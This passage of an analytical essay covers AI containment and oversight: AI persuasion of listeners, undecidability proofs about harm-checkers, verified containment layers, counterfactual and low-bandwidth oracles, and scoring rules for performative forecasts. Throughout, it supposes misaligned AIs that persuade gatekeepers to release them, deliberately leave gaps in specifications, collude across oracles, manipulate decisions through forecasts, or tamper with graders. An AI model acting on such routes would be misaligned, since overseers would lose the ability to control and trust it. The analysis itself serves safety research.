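| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters' coaching included practice against the AI that had beaten them. Among listeners who initially opposed the statement, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the human groups. Listeners could also give some of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers whose firm had spent years raising money for the same charity.

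Narrowing the AI's output channel made it less persuasive, as supporters of boxing would hope. The AI usually wrote 294 words in under a second, while elite debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. But the restricted AI was still as persuasive as a coached champion. The restriction probably worked because current models persuade by supplying many claims, and a more capable system might need only a few well-chosen ones.

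Listeners were poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of the persuader's claims that were wrong (a correlation of 0.05). The AI's lead was also somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points) than among the better informed (5.4 points). Both results fit premise 4, that overseers cannot tell true from false on unfamiliar matters.

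When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 listeners again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An overseer who could wait several months before deciding to release an AI might therefore recover from a persuasive conversation. Waiting helps less with bad advice that people have already followed, because the new lining stays in the pipes even after the engineers forget the argument for it.

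### From voters to overseers

A shift in political opinion is weak evidence about what trained overseers would do. The listeners were paid survey participants who did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. They had little reason to be suspicious and lost nothing by changing their minds. An overseer would know that the speaker might be hostile, could consult colleagues, and could follow a procedure that limits the speaker's influence on the decision.

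Political questions also depend largely on values, so moving ten points towards a policy is not necessarily a mistake. A listener may have sensibly changed their view after learning something true about housing. An overseer checking a pipe lining needs to know whether it is poisonous, and an average shift in agreement does not show how often they would get that wrong. Overseers might also resist a speech about freedom but accept a false result in chemistry, because resisting pressure and detecting errors are different skills.

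In some ways, however, the overseers are worse placed than the listeners. They may talk to the AI every day for years about subjects it knows far better than they do, whereas the listeners talked for 15 minutes about public policy. An AI that needs only one harmful plan approved can also keep trying after most of its attempts fail. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that misaligned systems could sway their auditors, but they did not test this. Testing it requires questions with known right answers and an adviser that argues for wrong ones, as in later experiments with judges who know less than their advisers.

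## Software that judges or confines a program

An AI cannot persuade software that only compares the AI's output with a fixed list. Designers could therefore use a program as the gatekeeper, since a program does not tire or develop ambitions, and have it examine an AI's code before anyone runs it. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that this cannot work in general. It proves that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether running that program on that input will harm people. The proof is short and correct, but it establishes much less than the title suggests.

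### The halting problem

The proof relies on Alan Turing's result from the 1930s that no general procedure can decide for every program whether it stops.

Suppose somebody had written such a program, Halt(P, X), which always finishes and correctly reports whether program P stops when it runs on input X. A program is a piece of text, so it can serve as an input, even to itself. A programmer could then use Halt to write another program, Contrary, which takes any program P and does one of two things:

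- If Halt(P, P) returns "stops", Contrary runs forever.
- If Halt(P, P) returns "runs forever", Contrary stops.

When Contrary is run on its own text, it runs forever if Halt predicts that it will stop, and it stops if Halt predicts that it will run forever. Halt is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

If a program eventually stops, anyone can confirm this by running it and waiting, but waiting can't show that a program runs forever, because it might stop at the next step.

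### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and his co-authors show that a perfect detector of harmful programs would solve the halting problem. They assume that designers have an exact definition of harm and that the programming language contains an instruction, HarmHumans, which causes harm and then finishes.

1. Suppose that a program Harm(R, D) always finishes and correctly reports whether running program R on input D harms people.
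2. Choose any program T and any input I. Write a program called HaltHarm that first runs T on I, sealed off so that T cannot affect the outside world. If T stops, HaltHarm then carries out HarmHumans.
3. HaltHarm harms people only if it reaches its second instruction, and it reaches that instruction only if T stops on I.
4. Give HaltHarm and the pair (T, I) to Harm, without running HaltHarm. If Harm returns "harmful", T stops on I. If it returns "harmless", T runs forever.
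5. This works for every T and every I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. No program can do that, so Harm cannot exist.

HaltHarm does not need to be intelligent. T could be a simple search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, open since 1742, is that no such number exists, so a checker that judged this version of HaltHarm correctly would settle the conjecture. The proof does not involve misinformation either, since the checker can read every line of HaltHarm and nothing in the code is disguised.

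The argument applies to superintelligence only through the further assumption that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any other program. An ordinary laptop can do this too, within the limits of its memory, so if the theorem showed that nobody can contain a superintelligence, it would show the same about a laptop. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that people run billions of programs every day without any formal guarantee and without serious harm. They doubt that superintelligence would be safe in the same practical sense, which is reasonable but does not follow from the theorem.

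They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise". A strategy that blocks everything, such as leaving an AI switched off, prevents all harm but does not count as containment, because it also stops the machine when there is no reason to predict harm. The theorem rules out perfectly sorting harmful programs from harmless ones, but an overseer can prevent harm without sorting them perfectly.

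### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice generalised Turing's result in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. His theorem covers semantic properties, which depend only on what a program does, not on how it is written. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Rice proved that, for any non-trivial semantic property, no program can decide for every program whether that program has the property.

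The proof uses the same method as HaltHarm. It starts with a program that has the property and adds a run of T on I before it. The combined program behaves like the original if T stops, and like a program that does nothing if T runs forever. A perfect detector of the property could therefore determine whether T stops, provided that a program that does nothing lacks the property. If a program that does nothing has the property, the proof starts with a program that lacks it instead.

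"Never harms anyone" and "displays superintelligence" are both non-trivial semantic properties. The number of lines in a program is not a semantic property, and anyone can count them. Overseers can use this difference by requiring code to be written in a form that makes its behaviour easy to judge.

### Refusing whatever the checker cannot prove safe

If a programming language has only one instruction that can perform a forbidden action, a checker can accept every program that lacks this instruction and refuse all the others. It will refuse some harmless programs, such as one that contains the instruction in a line that never runs, but it will never accept a program that performs the forbidden action. The theorem applies only to checkers that must be right about every program, so it doesn't rule out this one.

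Alfonseca and his co-authors concede that approximate solutions exist, and conclude that the best case is "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". The first version of their paper, which Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) posted under the same title, lacks this concession. The concession is still too small. A cautious checker errs only by rejecting harmless programs, so the rate at which it accepts harmful ones can be exactly zero.

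In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) works out what such a checker can guarantee. The checker must accept some programs and refuse others, so it needs a checkable list that contains all of the first group and none of the second. The list may include any other programs. The Linux operating system already applies this idea to small programs that extend its core, accepting only those that its verifier can prove safe.

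For any set of checkable rules that never certifies a harmful program, Pérez-Acle constructs a harmless program, about as long as the rules, that they fail to certify. This program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. Certifying the program would therefore make it harmful, so the rules never certify it, and it searches forever without harming anyone.

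A cautious checker could refuse that program without losing anything useful, so the more important question is how many useful programs it would also refuse. Pérez-Acle ran all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a simple language. In 98.2 percent of cases, cautious methods determined whether the forbidden action ever occurred, and they were never wrong. However, these programs are far simpler than any useful AI.

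Alfonseca and his co-authors think restricted programs would be no use for containing a superintelligence. They argue that the machine needs a full programming language, and must take the state of the world as its input, to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. This is an argument for the weaker form of the claim, that no constraint both leaves an AI useful and holds at every level of intelligence, but it goes well beyond anything they prove.

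In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) reply that designers choose what to build and do not have to accept an arbitrary program. A standard neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input, so it always finishes. If the input has L bits, a tester could in principle try all 2^L possible inputs, which makes the question decidable. The test is still impractical, because a 40-character sentence takes up about 320 bits, and 2^320 is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

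Melo and his co-authors propose a filter as a more practical method. A separate judge program checks each output of the network, and the filter replaces any output the judge rejects with a standard one that it accepts. This works for any network that always finishes running, however intelligent it is, but it guarantees only that the judge accepts the final output. To protect the customers of the water company that asked an AI for a cheap pipe lining, the judge would have to recognise from a description that the lining was poisonous. Melo and colleagues say the main practical difficulty is defining the judge.

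### A fixed step limit

A time limit also makes the question decidable. Suppose the system stops any program after 1,000 steps. A checker can run the program for 1,000 steps in a sealed simulation and see whether it performs the forbidden action. This check always finishes and gives the right answer, even for HaltHarm.

One of Pérez-Acle's test programs squares one whole number after another until it finds a square of at least a million, then performs the forbidden action. This happens at step 1,001. With a limit of 1,000 steps, the checker correctly accepts the program, because the system will stop it one step before the action. With a limit of 2,000, the checker finds the action and rejects the program. The limit has to apply to the real run as well as the test, because a program accepted after a 1,000-step test could perform the action if the real system let it continue.

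Checking a program can take a long time even when the program's running time is limited. A program can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts, if the checker finishes early enough to leave it time. A checker that is always right must therefore sometimes run for about as long as the limit. Pérez-Acle wrote such a program for each of eight checkers, and only the checker that ran the program for the full limit predicted it correctly. When checking takes that long, designers might as well run the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment that can block the forbidden action when the program attempts it.

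Ordinary programs cause much less trouble. Pérez-Acle also generated 2.2 million programs at random, and only 1.6 percent were unsafe. Short tests caught most of the unsafe ones, even among the longest programs, which had 24 instructions.

| Length of test | Unsafe 24-instruction programs that the test missed |
|---|---|
| 8 steps | 30.2% |
| 16 steps | 2.9% |
| 32 steps | 0.2% |
| 128 steps | None |

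The difficulty therefore comes mainly from programs written to defeat the checker, but a misaligned AI might write such programs.

A program can also cause harm after it stops. It could print the recipe for the pipe lining at step 500 and finish within its limit, and the lining could poison people ten years later. The checker can detect that the recipe was printed, but it would need information about chemistry to recognise the harm. A step limit makes it possible to decide whether a program carries out a particular instruction, but not whether its output will harm people.

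### The five-state busy beaver

Alfonseca and his co-authors use the busy beaver problem to show how hard containment would be in practice. The problem concerns Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape by following a table of rules, with roughly one row for each state. One form of the problem is to find the longest a machine with a given number of states can run on a blank tape before stopping. When they wrote, mathematicians had the answer for up to four states. About 40 five-state machines seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. Because a superintelligence would be vastly more complicated, Alfonseca and his co-authors thought it reasonable to assume that judging one would be harder still.

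Hundreds of people working together online have since settled the five-state case. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof, which one contributor released in spring 2024 in a form that a computer can check. The longest-running five-state machine that stops takes 47,176,870 steps. In 1990 Allen Brady, who had solved the four-state case, predicted that nobody would ever prove this.

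The proof covers 181,385,789 machines. Contributors wrote programs called deciders, each of which determines whether the machines in a large family halt, and ran every machine through a series of them. None of the deciders worked on thirteen of the machines, which needed individual proofs. One of these runs chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps before it settles into a repeating pattern.

It is now known that any five-state machine that starts on a blank tape and is still running after 47,176,870 steps will never stop. No single method can find such a limit for every number of states. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 748-state machine that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory. If those axioms are consistent, the machine runs forever, but the axioms cannot prove that it does. Even for some six-state machines, deciding whether they stop looks very hard.

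The theorem therefore stands, although its illustration now shows how far people can get without a universal method. Alfonseca and his co-authors say that the problem can be solved for any given number of states, with methods that grow more complex as the number increases. But a program's size doesn't reliably indicate how hard it is to judge. A million-line program is easy to clear if it lacks the forbidden instruction, while a program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture is hard to judge even though it takes only a few lines.

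### Impossibility theorems from 2026

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, extends the argument to an AI that rewrites its own code. He first concludes that no verifier can be infallible, approve every safe system and also run in a reasonable time. This does not rule out a cautious checker that may reject some safe systems. He also grants that an exhaustive search can settle whether one fixed, finite system is safe, though it may take impossibly long. The problem becomes undecidable again when the guarantee must cover every possible finite arrangement of hardware, but a project running one system on known machines does not need that guarantee.

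His theorem about self-modification applies Rice's theorem to a new property, whether a program keeps its safety status after its next change. No algorithm can decide this for every program. The theorem does not imply his conclusion that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing.

The theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but it can still be possible to prove that a particular program will stay safe. Suppose that a program counts as safe if it always outputs a number other than 13, and that each new version outputs one more than the last. A program that outputs nothing is unsafe, and so is its next version, which has no number to add one to. A program that always outputs 12 is safe now but will be unsafe after its next change. The conditions of the theorem therefore hold. Yet a program that starts at 14 goes on to output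 15, then 16, then 17, so it is easy to prove that every version will be safe, even though its behaviour never stops changing.

A project could therefore reject every modification that lacks a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita discusses a similar option and notes that it would prevent the AI from doing safe things whose proofs are too complex.

Another of his theorems concerns checkers that observe a system's behaviour on a finite set of inputs and approve it if all the outputs are correct. An AI that behaves well on exactly those inputs and badly on all others will pass. This is a general version of what Volkswagen's software did, and a good reason not to rely on tests alone. But the AI has to be built around a list of test inputs fixed in advance, so the construction does not work against inputs that overseers choose secretly at random. The theorem also does not cover checkers that read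 the AI's code, where they might find the list.

Gumbau Mezquita also considers having one AI supervise another. He argues that an adequate supervisor must be as general as the system below it, and therefore just as impossible to verify, so adding more supervisors never solves the problem. This assumes that a supervisor has to understand everything the other system might do and that every supervisor modifies itself, though designers could forbid self-modification.

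*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) combines Turing's result with Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove some statements. It concludes that sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. That may well be true, but an unpredictable system can still be confined, just as a roulette ball always lands in a numbered pocket even though nobody can predict which one.

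### Proving the container safe

Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, verify the ordinary software between an AI agent and the outside world rather than trying to predict the AI. The agent, which carries out tasks on a user's behalf, can open files and use tools only by sending requests to this software, which they call the containment layer. The layer either carries out or rejects each request. Each request must have one of a few fixed forms, such as a request to read a particular file.

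In their proof, Moon and Varshney replace the AI with an empty procedure. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, treats this procedure as able to return any request of a permitted form at any time. They call the procedure an oracle, meaning a source of arbitrary values rather than an AI that answers questions. The proof must show that the containment layer obeys its policy for any requests in any order.

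Suppose, for example, that the policy allows the AI to read files in one folder and nowhere else. The layer checks each request, reads the file if it is in that folder, and otherwise does nothing. Neither outcome breaks the policy, and this is true of every request, whatever the AI's reason for making it.

Real software is more complicated, so Moon and Varshney compare a simple model of what the layer should do with a detailed model of how it works. Their soundness theorem has two conditions:

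- Every step of the simple model obeys its policy, whatever sequence of requests arrives.
- The two models start in matching states. For every step of the detailed model, the simple model can take a matching step with the same request, after which their states still match. If the simple step obeys its policy, the detailed step obeys the real policy.

If both conditions hold, the detailed model always obeys the real policy. The proof considers one request at a time. When a request arrives, the second condition supplies a matching step in the simple model. The first condition guarantees that this step is allowed, so the detailed step is allowed too. The states of the two models still match afterward, so the same argument applies to the next request.

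The containment guarantee holds at any level of capability because the proof covers every possible sequence of requests, including whichever one a superintelligence would choose. It doesn't conflict with Rice's theorem, because Moon and Varshney need a proof about only one program, the containment layer, which its designers can write in a form that makes the proof possible.

They applied the method to PocketFlow, a small framework for building AI agents, using an interface with four kinds of request. The policy limits which files the AI can read, which tools it can use and how many steps it can take. Language models wrote the specifications and proofs, and Dafny checked each part in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. The two researchers have not yet shown that the method scales to frameworks with dozens of kinds of request.

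### The assumptions behind the guarantee

The guarantee holds in practice only if the AI can affect the outside world solely through the interface that the proof describes. The proof does not cover hardware faults, operating system flaws, or information leaked through the timing of the AI's actions. Ordinary boxes depend on a similar assumption. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests, because a mistake had left the supposedly isolated tests connected to the internet. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the isolation had worked as intended.

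The trusted base of a guarantee is everything that must work as assumed for the guarantee to apply in reality. For Moon and Varshney's system it includes:

- the policy, which must forbid what people actually want to prevent;
- the definitions that link the simple model to the detailed one;
- the assumption that no outside effect bypasses the interface;
- the code that turns the AI's raw output into a request of a permitted form;
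- Dafny's proof checker and its compiler, which produces the software that runs.

The trusted base does not include the AI, its training or its instructions, so the proof applies without any assumptions about the AI's aims.

An error in the specification can go unnoticed. In one of Moon and Varshney's experiments, the agent could take an action that the specification template had no field to describe. The language model writing the specification left the nearest field empty. The rule about that field then held automatically, because the field contained nothing that could violate it. The proof passed Dafny and three further quality checks, although the rule no longer restricted the action. Moon and Varshney recommend an extra check for this problem. A misaligned AI with the same job could leave such a gap deliberately, and overseers who learned that the software had passed verification would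 then believe something false about it.

Moon and Varshney argue that the remaining uncertainty, whether the deployed software matches the specification, depends on engineering and not on how capable the AI is. This is only partly right, because although the AI's intelligence does not determine whether a gap exists, it may well determine whether the AI finds it. They mention a flaw in the core of Linux that went undetected for nearly a decade, and a more capable AI would be more likely to discover the next one. The theorem holds at every level of intelligence, but a slightly false assumption that causes no trouble with a weak AI may fail completely with a strong one.

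The guarantee also depends on how much the interface allows. If it permits the request "run any command on this computer", the proof provides hardly any protection. A narrower interface protects people better but limits what the AI can do for them.

### Permitted messages that mislead

Moon and Varshney state that their method does not cover truthfulness, non-deception or non-manipulation. A policy can refer to the form of a request, its details and the state of the system, but not to what a message means to the person who reads it, so it cannot require the message to be true.

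Suppose the water company puts its AI behind a verified layer that only lets it send reports to the engineers. If the assumptions hold, the AI can never operate a pump or write to anyone outside the company, however intelligent it is. But the policy allows a report that recommends the poisonous lining, so the layer delivers it, and the engineers still have to judge the advice for themselves.

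## Question-answering systems with no reason to mislead

The water company's engineers have to judge advice from an AI that may have a reason to mislead them. Designers could instead try to remove that reason, and then the last step of the argument from misinformation would fail.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose two oracle designs and evaluate them under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that its box has no technical flaws. They also assume that at least one of its possible answers would eventually get it released, perhaps through the kind of persuasion that worked on human gatekeepers, and that release brings the highest possible reward. Under these assumptions, an ordinary oracle gives that answer to any question.

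### Rewards for answers that nobody reads

Switching the oracle off before anyone reads its answer would remove its incentive to mislead, because a later release could not increase its reward. But it would also have no incentive to answer well. The counterfactual oracle keeps the early shutdown and adds a small chance that a machine will grade the answer.

1. People ask for the value of some quantity F, such as a company's profit next year. The oracle's answer, o, goes into sealed storage.
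2. A random draw determines whether an erasure event, E, occurs.
3. If E does not occur, the oracle receives zero reward and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
4. If E occurs, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits until it can measure F, then rewards the oracle according to how close the answer was.

The reward is R = I_E × S(F, o), where I_E is 1 if E occurs and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, a formula for grading forecasts that gives the highest expected score to a forecaster who reports the value they actually expect. One example is S(F, o) = −(F − o)².

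Let m be the expected value of F given that E occurs, and let v be its variance, a measure of how unpredictable F is in that case. The oracle earns nothing without E, so with this scoring rule its expected reward is

P(E) × [−v − (m − o)²].

An answer that nobody reads has no effect on F, so the oracle cannot change m or v. It can change only the last term, a penalty that is zero when o = m. Its best answer is therefore the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer.

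The oracle gets no extra reward for an answer that persuades people to open the box, because people read answers only when the reward is already fixed at zero. The derivation doesn't limit the oracle's intelligence or the length of its answers. A more capable oracle would simply estimate m better. One erasure event can cover many questions, with the rewards added together.

### A forecast that raises profits

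The counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, which may differ from what happens when people do read it. To show the difference, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. A company earns a baseline profit b if nobody reads the forecast, and 0.7b + 0.6o if investors and customers read it, where o is the forecast profit.

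For a company with a baseline of 6, the counterfactual oracle learns to answer 6. Once people publish that answer, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, so the forecast is 1.8 too low. During training, the network's error fell to zero on erased forecasts but not on published ones.

A self-confirming forecast comes true after people have read it. For this company it must satisfy x = 4.2 + 0.6x, which gives x = 10.5. An oracle rewarded for published forecasts under the squared-error rule would do best by answering 10.5. The forecast would be correct, but it would also have raised the company's profit by three quarters. Few people would object to that, but the same incentive would reward an oracle for causing a recession it had forecast.

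People who know how a forecast affects profits can work out the 7.8 themselves. The answer of 6 may mislead people who don't know this, even though the oracle had no reason to mislead them.

### Questions that nobody can score

The design needs ground truth, a measurement of the right answer that the oracle cannot influence. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment works. People must test the treatment whenever an erasure occurs, because the possibility of that test is the oracle's only reason to answer correctly when there is no erasure.

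Suppose the water company asks how many people a new pipe lining will poison over ten years. To grade the answer after an erasure, the company would have to install the lining somewhere and wait ten years. It could instead ask how the lining will perform in a six-month laboratory test, because that answer is much easier to grade. The engineers would then have to decide whether six months in a laboratory is a good guide to ten years underground, and they may not know the fact that shows it isn't.

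Asking the oracle to design a lining is harder still, because an automatic system could grade the design only by building and testing it. The oracle's output would then affect the world even though nobody had read it. Other questions, such as whether a law is just, have no measurable answer. The system could compare the oracle's answer with one that an expert wrote independently, but this would reward the oracle for predicting the expert's answer, including any mistakes. The counterfactual oracle is therefore a good reply to the argument from misinformation, but only for questions with measurable answers.

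Other oracles can also interfere. If people respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, the first will forecast a world in which people have read the second's answer. A commenter on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, a forum post about the design, extends this to rival organisations. If each makes its own random draws, one organisation's oracle learns from cases in which investors still read the others' forecasts, and the oracles may learn manipulative forecasts from one another.

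### Choosing from a list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design is the low-bandwidth oracle. People read every answer, but the oracle must choose each one from a fixed list, which in the extreme case contains only yes and no. If no answer on the list leads to release, an oracle whose goal is to escape cannot do so, and it has no reason to give up the reward for a correct answer. This assumes that it cannot send extra messages by staying silent or by timing its answers.

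For longer lists, people could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter messages. They would have to guess what a superintelligence could achieve with a few words, and they may guess wrong for the same reason that a tenth-century reader would misjudge an air conditioner.

The reward depends on what happens after people read the answer. If the oracle is asked which company on a list will have the best share performance over the next week, the reward can fall evenly from 1 for the best performer to 0 for the worst. To choose a research project, people could fund both the oracle's suggestion and a randomly chosen one, then reward the oracle according to how much better its suggestion turned out. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow this comparison to be entirely subjective. That makes many more questions possible, but it also rewards the oracle for picking a project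 that merely looks successful when people judge it.

Because people always read the oracle's answer, the answer may influence the outcome it predicts. For example, naming a share can push up its price. The design is safest when publishing the answer doesn't change which answer is best, and least safe when naming an unlikely possibility is enough to make it likely.

The oracle's reward must also end with each answer, because an oracle that tried to maximize its total reward over a hundred questions could give answers that are individually harmless but together lead to its release. It could also make its future work easier. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that an oracle whose only goal is to reduce its future prediction errors has an incentive to control events and to manipulate users into asking questions with more predictable answers.

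Using several oracles creates a similar problem. A 5-bit answer is one of 2⁵ = 32 possible messages. Suppose people are confident that all 32 are safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Together, the two replies form one of 32 × 32 = 1,024 possible 10-bit messages, and people have no grounds for thinking that all of those are safe.

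Suppose two oracles each supply half of an answer. Each does best by giving its half correctly if people can check the first half, reward the first oracle and shut it down before consulting the second. If people can grade only the complete answer, the oracles can each supply half of a dangerous message, and both benefit when that message gets them released.

If the water company asks the oracle whether a lining is safe and installs it when the oracle says yes, a one-bit answer is enough to poison the city. Restricting the oracle to a list of answers prevents this only if every answer on the list is safe to act on. For example, the company could list 32 linings that other cities have used for decades without harm, and ask which will be cheapest to maintain. A hostile oracle could then waste money but could not choose a poisonous lining, provided that people were right that all 32 are safe.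 This protection does not depend on the oracle's aims or intelligence, but it limits the oracle to options that people have already found and checked.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

People read and act on most useful forecasts. Researchers call a forecast performative when it influences the outcome it describes. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) says this happens whenever a model's predictions concern people. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies what proper scoring rules reward in such cases.

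In one of their examples, a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of a bank run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the forecast probability is p, the actual probability becomes p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9). Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent are therefore all self-confirming. Suppose the AI earns 2q − p² − (1 − p)², where q is the probability it gave to whatever happened. This is the quadratic scoring rule, which is proper when forecasts don't affect outcomes. The formula gives these expected scores:

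| Forecast of a bank run | Actual probability once published | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

An AI trying to forecast bank runs accurately does best by announcing that a run is certain, because the announcement makes a run almost certain, and near-certain events are easier to forecast. It needs no hostility towards banks to do this. Its forecast is nearly accurate, so checking it against what happened would not reveal that the forecast helped cause the run.

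When there are two possible outcomes and a known limit on how strongly forecasts influence them, designers can choose a scoring rule under which the forecast with the highest expected score is as accurate as they like. But such a rule must reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and his co-authors imagine paying an expert millions of dollars for forecasts near two thirds and a few cents for forecasts near one half. The expert would still prefer either the highest or the lowest self-confirming forecast. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero.

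A forecaster can sometimes avoid the problem by making the forecast conditional on how people react. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses the example of Covid-19. Suppose the government imposes social distancing if the forecast is for many cases, and does nothing if it is for few. Neither forecast can be correct, because distancing keeps cases low and doing nothing lets them rise. But the forecaster can correctly say that there will be many cases without distancing and few with it. This works when the forecast affects the outcome only through the government's decision.

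Conditional forecasts give the forecaster a new way to cheat, by influencing which decision people make. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives an example from earlier work in which action A succeeds with probability 50 percent and action B with probability 25 percent. The decision maker picks whichever action the forecaster rates higher. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result, which averages −0.69 if it is honest and the decision maker picks A. If it falsely gives A a 20 percent chance, the decision maker picks B. The forecaster's average score then rises to −0.56, because B usually fails and its result is therefore easier to predict.

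Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and reward each one with its own score minus the average score of the others. If both tell the same lie about A, their scores cancel and each gets zero. If one of them instead gives A its true 50 percent, and the decision maker acts on the more favourable forecast, the decision maker still picks A. The honest forecaster then averages −0.69 while the liar averages −0.92, so the honest one gains about 0.22. Steering the decision towards an easy prediction no longer helps, because it raises everyone's score equally.

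Hudson proves that under this arrangement the decision maker always chooses the best action in equilibrium, when no forecaster can do better by changing its own report. A scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can achieve this only if it makes the forecasters compete in this way. In experiments with eight actions and eight outcomes, competitive training prevented a model from learning to manipulate decisions and largely removed this behavior from models that had already learned it.

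The proofs assume that all the forecasters know the same true probabilities, although the experiments also worked when their predictions differed somewhat. The proofs also assume that forecasters care only about their scores. Two forecasters that both wanted to escape could still benefit from telling the same lie if it led to their release, even though their scores cancelled out.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects to the counterfactual approach because anyone who reads an answer knows that its premise, that nobody reads it, is false. But a self-confirming answer is no better when several are possible, because the oracle must then choose which future to bring about. Heitzig proposes a fixed rule that leaves the oracle no choice. In simple cases, the oracle reports a range. One end is the value that would occur with no forecast, and the other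 is the self-confirming value that people would reach by repeatedly publishing a forecast and updating it to match its effect.

The rule gives a range of 6 to 10.5 for the company with a baseline profit of 6. If readers treat any number in that range as the forecast, the company earns between 7.8 and 10.5, so the range remains correct after publication. But the range is less informative than a single number, which matters if the company needs a profit of 9 to survive.

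To compute the range, the system must estimate how people would react to answers that it never gives, and nobody can grade those estimates directly. Heitzig lists this as an open question. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, plan to train a predictor on questions about what would happen if it gave one answer or another, and also describe accurate evaluation as an open problem. Designers therefore still need ground truth, even when they no longer ask the oracle to answer as if nobody will read its output.

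### Whether the system wants its reward

All these incentive schemes assume that the system pursues the reward its designers specified, whereas a list of permitted answers restricts the system's output whatever its aims.

A small departure from this assumption can break the counterfactual oracle. Suppose an erasure occurs once in 1,000 answers, and an honest answer scores 100 points more than a manipulative one when the machine grades it. Honesty is then worth only 100/1,000 = 0.1 points on average. If the system also values its own release, even at 0.2 points, and a manipulative answer would reliably obtain it, the system does better by manipulating. Making erasures rarer lets people read more answers but weakens the system's incentive to answer honestly.

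Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that an oracle has an incentive to escape, but only because escape brings reward. They remove that reward by ending the episode before anyone reads the answer. Ending the episode at that point would not deter an oracle whose goal was freedom itself.

Designers write the reward formula but don't directly set the aims of the trained neural network. Training adjusts the network until it scores well, and networks with different aims can earn the same scores. The forum post on counterfactual oracles includes this among the problems the design doesn't solve. Its comments compare a system that tries to answer accurately with one that tries to make the grading machine record a high score. The two behave identically until they have a chance to tamper with the machine.

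Random grading helps somewhat. Christiano recommends a similar procedure in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, where the choice of which cases to grade comes after the system has answered. If the system cannot predict the choice, it cannot behave well only when it expects a grade. This protects strongly against frequent cheating but much less against a system that needs to cheat only once. If one answer in 1,000 were erased, there would be a 99.9 percent chance that people would read the answer in which the system cheated.

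Designers could also build the pretence into the system's reasoning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes systems that choose the best action in a deliberately altered model of the world and then carry it out in the real one. The paper uses this method to construct a counterfactual oracle. The method still requires the system to plan with the model its designers gave it.

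Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to train a system that has no preference about the effects of its answers. Their predictor learns from a fixed dataset that separates established facts from things people have said. Its training never rewards it for the effects of its answers, and its designers may not use those effects to choose between versions. A separate program withholds any answer that the predictor rates as too likely to cause harm.

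In their main theorem, Bengio and his co-authors bound the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor by R × C. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training error, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards those errors. The second argument is plausible but hard to confirm, since training might favour dangerous predictors through an accidental correlation nobody has thought of.

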